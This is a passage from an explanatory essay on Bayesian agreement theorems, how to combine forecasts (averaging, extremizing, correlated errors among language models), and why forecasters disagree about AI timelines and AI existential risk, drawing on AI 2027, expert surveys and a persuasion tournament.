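Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. A friend asks them how likely the coins are to match. Alice has heads, and Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason. As in the earlier example of the stranger's age and sex, their estimates are equal and common knowledge from the start, so repeating them would teach neither person anything. But if either named the side they saw, the other would know whether the coins match.

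Aaronson's limits on how quickly people agree do not rule out an outcome like this. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) looked for a condition that would rule it out. They measure an estimate's accuracy by its closeness to the estimate Alice and Bob would hold if they pooled all their evidence, even if that evidence is misleading.

### When agreement brings accuracy

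Knowing Alice's coin doesn't help someone who has seen neither coin, since that person would say 50% with or without it. But Bob, who has seen the other coin, can use it to work out the answer. Frongillo and colleagues call such pieces of information complements. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

Two trials of the same drug can be substitutes, meaning that each result improves an estimate less once the other is known. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of working, and Alice and Bob each run a separate trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. With neither result, the best estimate has an expected squared error of 0.25. One result reduces this to 0.21, a gain of 0.04. The other then reduces it to about 0.18, a gain of 0.03.

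The theorem requires a strong version of this condition, called rectangle substitutes, which must hold at the start and after any announcements that narrow down what each person might have seen. If it does, then once Alice and Bob are certain to agree, their estimate is the one they would have reached by sharing all their information, even if they have told each other very little.

The proof divides the range of possible estimates into narrow bands. When Alice and Bob nearly agree, Bob can almost always tell which band Alice's estimate is in, so hearing the band would barely change his own estimate. An outsider who knew only the band would gain little from the rest of Alice's evidence, because it could move his estimate only within the band. Since Alice's and Bob's evidence are substitutes, Bob can gain no more from the rest of Alice's evidence than the outsider would, so his estimate is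 already close to the pooled one.

The guarantee is much weaker when agreement is only approximate. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, their average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most

10 × ∛ε

If the typical gap is 1 percentage point, the limit on the typical error is about 54 points, which is too high to be useful. A limit of 10 points would require a gap of about 0.006 points. Real errors may be far smaller than the limit, but the theorem can't show that two experts who are a point apart have pooled what they know.

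*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves a different guarantee that holds for any shared prior. Once two Bayesians agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear formula for their combined information, meaning one that multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results.

Suppose Alice reads a faulty thermometer, and Bob knows how many degrees too high it reads. Bob's knowledge alone doesn't help him estimate the temperature, so their information is not substitutable. But the true temperature is a linear formula, her reading minus his correction, so they must have the right temperature by the time they agree. With the two coins, no linear formula does better than always saying 50%, so the guarantee holds but ensures no more accuracy than that.

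The thermometer example also shows why Alice and Bob need to talk. Bob's first estimate is the usual temperature for the season, whatever he knows about the thermometer, so no method of combining the two first estimates could recover his correction. Once he hears Alice's estimate, he can work out her reading and correct it. Collina and colleagues prove that first estimates can be inadequate in this way even when everyone's best estimate follows a linear formula. A survey that asks each expert for a single number can therefore lose information that a second round would have revealed.

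### Agreeing on a bad decision

Experts often exchange recommendations rather than probabilities. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct games in which people immediately agree on an action but do very badly.

In one version, Alice and Bob each receive a random digit from 0 to 9 and have to name the last digit of the sum of their digits. A correct answer pays $99, or $100 if the answer is 0. Alice's own digit leaves all ten answers equally likely, so she recommends 0 for the extra dollar, and Bob does the same. Neither has a reason to change, and they are right 10% of the time, though they would be right every time if Alice told Bob her digit.

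Adding people can make this worse. Suppose three people each have a digit and must name the last digits of two sums: the first person's digit plus the second's, and the second's plus the third's. They would all recommend two zeros and be right 1% of the time.

Agreement can't be arbitrarily bad if a short conversation could have earned two people a good reward. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if two people can earn a certain average reward by exchanging *c* yes-or-no messages, they earn at least that reward divided by 2^(c/2) once their agreement has become permanent. This minimum is half the reward for two messages and about 3% for ten.

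Permanent agreement can also take a long time. Suppose Alice and Bob hold whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or one apart, and they have to say which. If Alice has 50, she thinks there is about a 43% chance that Bob has 50 and about a 29% chance each that he has 49 or 51, so she says "different". At first, only someone holding 1 or 100 would say "equal", because those numbers have one neighbour instead of two. When neither says it, both learn that nobody holds 1 or 100. In the next round, only someone holding 2 or 99 would say "equal", and so on.

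If both hold the number 50, they agree on the wrong answer 49 times before they both say "equal". They could have found the right answer at once by saying whether their numbers were odd or even. So when committee members hold facts that matter when combined, a unanimous recommendation is a poor reason to end the discussion.

### What an average leaves out

When experts don't talk to each other, someone else has to combine their estimates, often by averaging them. Suppose Alice and Bob both began at 50% on whether a drug works, and each now says 70%. The average is 70%, which is right if they both read the same trial. If they read different trials with independent errors, each trial multiplied the odds by 7/3, and the two together give

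(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9

Odds of 49 to 9 correspond to about 84%.

Both said 70%, but they did not agree in Aumann's sense because neither knew the other's estimate. If they know their trials were independent, both will move to 84% when they hear each other's estimates. Someone who only averages their first estimates will miss this update and get 70%.

The right answer also depends on where they started:

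| Shared prior | Joint estimate if both saw the same evidence | Joint estimate if their evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% |

If the prior is 90%, Alice and Bob have each seen evidence against the drug. Their combined evidence lowers the probability well below either person's estimate.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran and three co-authors proposed that people who learn each other's probabilities should multiply their odds. Two people at 70% move to 84%, while one at 70% and one at 30% both move to 50%. If people averaged their probabilities instead, a colleague who gave the same number could never make anyone more confident. Multiplying the odds gives the right answer only if the evidence is independent and the shared prior is 50%.

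Forecasting researchers often make a similar correction, called extremizing, which pushes an average away from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power *a*:

new odds = (old odds)^a

If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues argued for this adjustment in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that each forecaster knows she has only part of the evidence, so she sensibly stays closer to 50% than the whole group should. The other is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the average towards the middle.

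The right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If five forecasters with a prior of 50% all say 70%, *a* should be 1 if they saw the same evidence and 5, giving a group forecast of 99%, if their evidence was independent. Real groups fall in between. A forecaster can choose *a* by testing it on past questions, but this works only if the overlap is similar on the new ones. If the prior was 90%, extremizing an average of 70% moves it in the wrong direction.

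### How people use each other's estimates

In experiments, people tend to give others' estimates too little weight. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to date historical events, showed them someone else's answers and let them revise their own. On average, people gave their own answer about 70% of the weight, although equal weights usually work better when two people are equally accurate. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the other person's.

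Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) found that such averages combine two habits. People sometimes split the difference, but they often choose one of the two answers, usually their own. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged the two answers.

Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page (1990) ran an experiment closer to Aumann's model. They gave people private evidence, collected their estimates, announced a summary of everyone's answers, and let them estimate again over several rounds. People behaved roughly as the Bayesian model predicted, but they pooled less of their information than perfect Bayesians would have.

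People can also exchange their reasons. The Good Judgment Project competed in a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2011. It randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams that could share information and debate. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

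Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams attracted better forecasters. But the comparison does not show whether team members gained from each other's evidence, corrected each other's mistakes or just tried harder. If they did share evidence, there is less reason to extremize their average.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, ran a similar test on two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model forecast 31 questions from a tournament, saw the median human forecast and then revised its own. Both models revised more when they had started further from the human median. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. But a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median scored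 about 0.12, significantly better than either model's revision.

### When forecasters share their mistakes

How much a group gains from another member depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as everyone else. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen forecasters are worth about four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.65, they are worth about one and a half, and adding a thousand more would hardly help.

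Language models are a current example, because companies train them on much of the same text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.83. This fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjustments for extreme values and for the size of the true answer. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging all fifteen estimates would have cut the systematic error by a factor of nearly four, but on one data set averaging them gave no reduction. Averaging repeated answers from one model does not solve the problem either, because it reduces the random variation in the answers but not the error they share.

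Voting can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

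Similar forecasts don't always mean shared mistakes, however. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for the results of 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them helped only slightly. Seven excellent forecasters with the same public information would also give similar probabilities.

Correlations between errors can be misleading too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and contrasts this with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Because the same outcome is subtracted from each model's probability, the errors correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently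 chose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at 0.86. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

Spiro also tested whether people had started to copy the models. After ChatGPT's release, forecasts on the website Metaculus moved towards the models' predictions, but the general movement towards the right answers could explain this. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it does not rule out copying.

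To see why different mistakes help, consider a formula from *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which divides an average's error into the accuracy of its members and the differences between them:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

If two forecasters give an event 60% and 80% and it happens, their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is their average squared error (0.10) minus the variance of their forecasts (0.01). More varied forecasts do not necessarily reduce the error of the average. If the two had said 40% and 100%, the average forecast and its squared error would be the same, because the forecasters' average squared error and the variance would both rise by 0.08.

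Studies have produced conflicting results on how well groups of language models forecast. In another part of their study, Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of twelve models with that of 925 people. The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected with only 31 questions. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15.

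Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got a much worse result from fifteen models on 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Averaging their log-odds, which gives more influence to estimates near 0% or 100%, did worse still. Giving confident forecasts more influence is a bad idea when the forecasters are often confidently wrong.

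Douven then used 160 earlier questions to choose a weight for each model. The weighted combination scored 0.241. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, with a correlation of 0.48, while a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a high estimate from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

This supports the idea that a weak forecaster with unusual mistakes can be more useful than a strong one who repeats what others say. The support is limited, though, because there were only fifteen models and their combined score barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' estimates, which scored 0.243. The formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, so much of its advantage over the plain average may come from avoiding extreme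 forecasts.

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that disagreement between language models is not evidence about the world. On this view, two models disagree because of how companies built and trained them, or because their answers vary randomly, not because they have seen different evidence. This is a good objection to counting two answers from the same model to the same question as two opinions, but it is less convincing for different models. If one model's training data included a drug trial that another's did not, their different answers may well reflect different evidence.

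Giving group members different evidence can also make their disagreements more informative. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model. When each member received a different part of the evidence, the group avoided herding, and its members revised their forecasts more than members who had all received the same evidence.

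## Disagreement about AI timelines

Anyone combining forecasts of advanced AI first has to check that they describe the same event. Median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, range from the late 2020s to the next century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but some exists because survey questions describe different events.

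### Which event, and on what conditions?

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build machines far more capable than people. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for two milestones. The first is an automated coder, reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

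The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Metaculus collects forecasts from the public, and the research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish on AI.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
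|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not settled | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not settled | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | November 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a set of language, maths and video-game tests | None | August 2028 |
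| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a long adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car and meets other criteria | None | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Same as the superforecasters | Same as the superforecasters | 2050 |
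| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

Kokotajlo's August figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's website. On 4 September, another reader there gave the later of the two Metaculus dates as February 2033.

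The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, yet a machine that outperforms people at every task could also do every job, so the date for doing every job should be no later than the date for outperforming people at every task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that the answers depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which it reached a given probability. Answers like these don't come from a single coherent set of probabilities, so it makes little sense to ask which of Aumann's premises fails when they differ from anyone else's.

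Forecasts can also differ because they are conditional on different things. The expert panel's median probability that AGI, as the panel defines it, will arrive before 2100 is 80%. A forecaster who gave that probability, and a median date of 2050 conditional on arrival before 2100, would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later. Kokotajlo's August date assumes that only technical difficulty slows AI down, and it would also be later if he allowed for government restrictions.

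Newspapers have added to the confusion by comparing different statistics. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues complain that several articles compared the most likely year in their old forecast with the median of their new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

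Careful forecasters change their dates by only a few years when they forecast a different milestone. In January 2026, for example, Lifland forecast the automated coder for mid-2032 and AGI for the start of 2035. Kokotajlo's AGI and the expert panel's AGI require broadly similar abilities, but the two median forecasts are more than 20 years apart. The conditions, and the need for most panelists to agree that AGI exists, might account for some of that gap, but most of it looks like real disagreement.

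### Two forecasters with one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland come close to the situation Aumann described. They work together, publish their forecasts side by side, and enter their estimates into the same mathematical model. Over several years their medians for AGI also came much closer together:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| First half of 2022 to July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
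| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 |

Most of the change was in Lifland's views. He attributes one of his revisions partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which could mean that he learned from them or that he was conforming.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both relied mainly on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, a difference that adds only five months over ten doublings. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude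 Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months.

In his own December 2025 forecast, Lifland also moved the model's median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and ignores possible shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the group's previous model's date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Kokotajlo mostly followed the model in December, but gave some weight to his feeling that the automated coder was less than five years away. He trusts such intuitions because they served him well in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

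The common prior is the premise most likely to fail here, particularly the part about how forecasting models go wrong. Both men know about Lifland's successful correction and Kokotajlo's successful scenario, but they can't tell from a couple of cases how large the next correction should be. They may also have been predicting dates for slightly different events. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that its members had not agreed on whether their forecasts should allow for deliberate slowdowns.

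Kokotajlo and Lifland each take the other's views into account. In August, Kokotajlo read some survey data as suggesting that one measure of AI's usefulness was doubling every 3.5 months, but he used 5 months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. One reader still found it odd that the authors had not persuaded each other, and said he would not change his own views much based on their work until they did.

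That reader is probably asking for too much, because the two-year gap between the medians is small compared with Lifland's uncertainty. In December, he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Someone who averaged the two forecasts would lose little by not knowing who was right.

Forecasters also have trouble stating their own posteriors. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones and said his views were not very stable on reflection. He had learned nothing new about AI in between but, like Hanson's would-be Bayesians, was still working out what he already had reason to believe.

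### What do simple failures indicate?

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil were both researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, when they debated timelines on its podcast in 2025. They avoided arguing about the word "AGI" by asking when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was at least 30 to 35.

Erdil pointed to simple problems that language models got wrong. In one, a password worth $3 is in one of ten files, and opening a file costs $1. Searching until the password turns up costs over $5 on average, so a sensible person would not start, but the models searched anyway. Erdil took such failures as a sign that the ability to plan and act in ordinary situations is a separate problem from mathematics or coding, and a much harder one. He thought evolution had refined this ability for far longer, which could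 make it harder to reproduce.

Barnett had seen models fail in similar ways but thought developers might fix these failures within years. He argued that games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until companies applied enough computing power. Erdil replied that this progress had required about a billionfold increase in computing power over a decade, and that companies could perhaps manage another thousandfold increase by 2030. He also expected new obstacles to appear as developers overcame old ones.

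Both men accepted that the failures were real. Erdil thought they would be unlikely if transformative AI were only a decade away, while Barnett thought they fitted that date fairly well. This is a difference in priors, like the one between the two pharmacologists. Lack of information or time to talk does not explain their disagreement well, since they were colleagues who had worked on the same questions and talked for four hours.

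Epoch AI describes a similar difference between Erdil and Lifland. People can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. More benchmark results may then not resolve the disagreement, just as Alice and Bob could not learn from more reports whether a drug worked or companies were hiding their failures.

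A third pair began with a larger disagreement. In the same month that *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. According to the AI Futures Project, *Asterisk* magazine published a joint statement by the two teams in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built it soon, and that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks.

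The statement shows that part of the dispute was about what would happen under different conditions. "AI is a normal technology" has no single date or test, so it isn't an event the two teams could assign probabilities to, as Aumann's theorem requires. Once they restate it as a claim about when strong AGI will arrive, the premise that fails is again most plausibly the common prior. Narayanan and Kapoor start from how slowly earlier technologies spread, while Kokotajlo and Lifland start from how quickly AI might improve itself. Both teams expect high benchmark scores, so those scores will do little to settle the dispute.

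### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Self-improvement requires AI to speed up AI research, and in 2026 forecasters disagreed about how much it already had. Much of the argument concerns surveys in which the AI company Anthropic asked its staff how much faster they coded with AI. The typical answer was 1.25 times as fast with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 4 times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

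The AI Futures Project tracks the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1. The gain grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. After allowing for Mythos Preview being above the long-term trend, the group estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their speed-up, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the overestimate had grown.

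A sceptic can point out that the two surveys aren't directly comparable. The first figure is a median from people chosen for being among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. METR's own study of software developers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. But METR thinks those figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

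Kokotajlo settled on a present speed-up of 2 times, with the gain doubling every 5 months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Small changes to these figures move the date a long way:

| Present speed-up | Time for the gain to double | Date of a 20-fold speed-up, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |
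| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

These dates come from a simple extrapolation that leaves out much of the group's full model. Using Anthropic's survey instead of the lowest figure from METR's study changes the result by about three years. The expert panel's 2050 is much further away, and to reach it someone has to doubt that the trend will continue or that coding speed is the right measure.

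One reader objected that making human coders faster does not show that AI can replace them. An AI that multiplied an engineer's output by 30 might still produce nothing without the engineer. Another commenter answered that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up indicates how close AI is to doing all of it. This inference seems reasonable for routine coding, but less so if the last tasks left to people are much harder than the rest.

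Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate the effect of Anthropic's reported gains. If M is the increase in code produced and β is the share of a researcher's time spent on coding, research speeds up by a factor of

M^β

This assumes that AI helps only with coding. If code output rises eightfold and coding takes half of research time, research becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. If coding takes a quarter of the time, research becomes 1.7 times as fast. If coding takes half the time but the amount of useful code only doubles, research becomes 1.4 times as fast. People who agree on how many lines of code are produced can therefore reach very different conclusions about how much faster research becomes.

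Other data have the same weakness. Epoch AI examined work on the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found signs of a growing speed-up. It warned that these signs were not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI and the researchers had to use language models to estimate it. A trial inside an AI company that randomly allowed or forbade AI on real tasks, with staff unable to opt out, would be much harder for either side to dismiss.

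### What only the laboratories know

AI companies use their models before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Staff also know about failed experiments and unpublished research plans. If staff and outsiders shared a prior and all trusted one another, the staff's forecasts alone could convey much of this evidence without revealing any secrets.

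But outsiders have reasons to discount what AI company staff predict. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, and excitement helps the company raise money. Suppose an outsider gives automated AI research a 30% chance of arriving by 2029. She thinks there is a 90% chance that some company researchers would publicly predict it if it were coming, and a 60% chance that they would if it were not. When they do predict it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and her probability rises to only 39%. If none of them had predicted it, the ratio would have been 1/4 and her probability would have fallen to about 10%.

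The AI Futures Project treats such predictions similarly. It gives them little weight, but notes that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think there won't be one by then.

Outsiders can also misjudge which results companies will withhold. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because they would attract scrutiny. According to Epoch AI, this is one likely reason the median forecast of 62% was lower than the best reported score, which was 82%.

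But private evidence is probably not the main cause of the longest-running disagreements. If it were, the release of each model should soon lead people to agree about what it shows. Barnett and Erdil disagreed about models that anyone could use, and people at the same company can have different timelines.

### Can anyone predict the next revision?

*Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the fact that people's timelines keep getting shorter among the reasons to expect AGI soon. The median fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and the Metaculus date has fallen by over two decades since 2022. Treating this trend as a reason to expect AGI soon conflicts with the rule that a Bayesian can't expect her own probability to move in a particular direction. Barnett raised a similar challenge in his debate with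 Erdil, asking why Erdil, if he kept shortening his timelines, didn't move to Barnett's dates at once.

If forecasters could see that their next revision would probably be downwards, they should have made it already. But a run of past downward revisions doesn't show that they could have predicted the next one. Lifland's median for AGI fell five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of five falls would have been 1 in 32. The revisions were not independent, though, because the success of large language models was one big surprise that people took several years to absorb. The same surprise affected most other forecasters, so their revisions add little evidence that the changes were predictable.

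Lifland's next revisions were in the opposite direction, to 2033 and then 2035. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070. It fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, rose to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and fell again that spring. Anyone who had extrapolated from their earlier revisions would have wrongly predicted how their forecasts changed in 2025.

The rule also applies to probabilities, but median dates can behave differently. Suppose a person thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, so her median is always ten years away. Every year without AGI will move her median date one year later. She can foresee this and still be rational, because she also allows for the chance that AGI arrives during the year. On average, she can expect her uncertainty to shrink. A reply on the AI Futures Project's website makes the same point about uncertainty, but adds that it could easily grow if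 AGI starts to look further away.

Kokotajlo came closer to breaking the rule in December 2025. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement of its new model that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected to move his forecast earlier when he revised it in one to three months, but he left his median unchanged. In April he moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, though he mostly cited public evidence for the change. He may have waited so that he could check the private information, or to avoid revealing it through his forecast. Readers who relied on his December median alone had a less accurate idea of his opinion than those who read the whole post.

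Some revisions come from correcting a model rather than from new evidence. The group's December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous one, more because of better modelling than because of developments in AI. The earlier model had mistakenly assumed that software research does not get harder as the easy ideas run out. A perfect Bayesian would never need such a correction. Lifland had partly anticipated the correction by placing his own forecast later than the old model's.

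### Did recent results narrow the gap?

The two sides could test their views with forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people answered questions about benchmarks, risks and AI's effects on the world.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
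| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

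Respondents forecast benchmark scores fairly well. They did worse on AI's effects, and underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance, so the results gave little reason to prefer either view. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey therefore hardly tested the views of people who expect AGI around 2050, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does.

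Kokotajlo and Lifland have also graded *AI 2027*. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August they put it at 70% to 90%, after dropping some older predictions from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well. The section on mid-2026 held up poorly, because China had not combined its AI projects and American companies were less secure than predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own predictions, and progress could still stall before AGI even if it keeps up with the scenario on coding.

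Kokotajlo is also reassured that three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have been biased without noticing.

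New evidence has changed people's forecasts without bringing them much closer together. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, so they remained roughly two years apart. They broadly agreed on what the new results meant and differed mainly in their starting forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 over the nine months to spring 2026, but those who expected AGI soonest were moving in the same direction.

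Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 is a sharper test. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher expects the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027, though he warns that the public may have to wait longer to judge if companies keep their best models private. He also points out that Anthropic never gave a probability for its prediction. If the company gave it 80% and a critic gave it 10%, a failure would favour the critic's view by 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1. If the company gave it only 20%, the ratio would be 90 to 80, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from the failure about whose view of AI was better.

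## Disagreement about AI risk

Some informed people think there is a one in five chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while others put it at about one in a thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people with such different views together to see whether they could persuade each other.

### A tournament designed to persuade

The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked through 172 forecasting questions together, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

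The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024). The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

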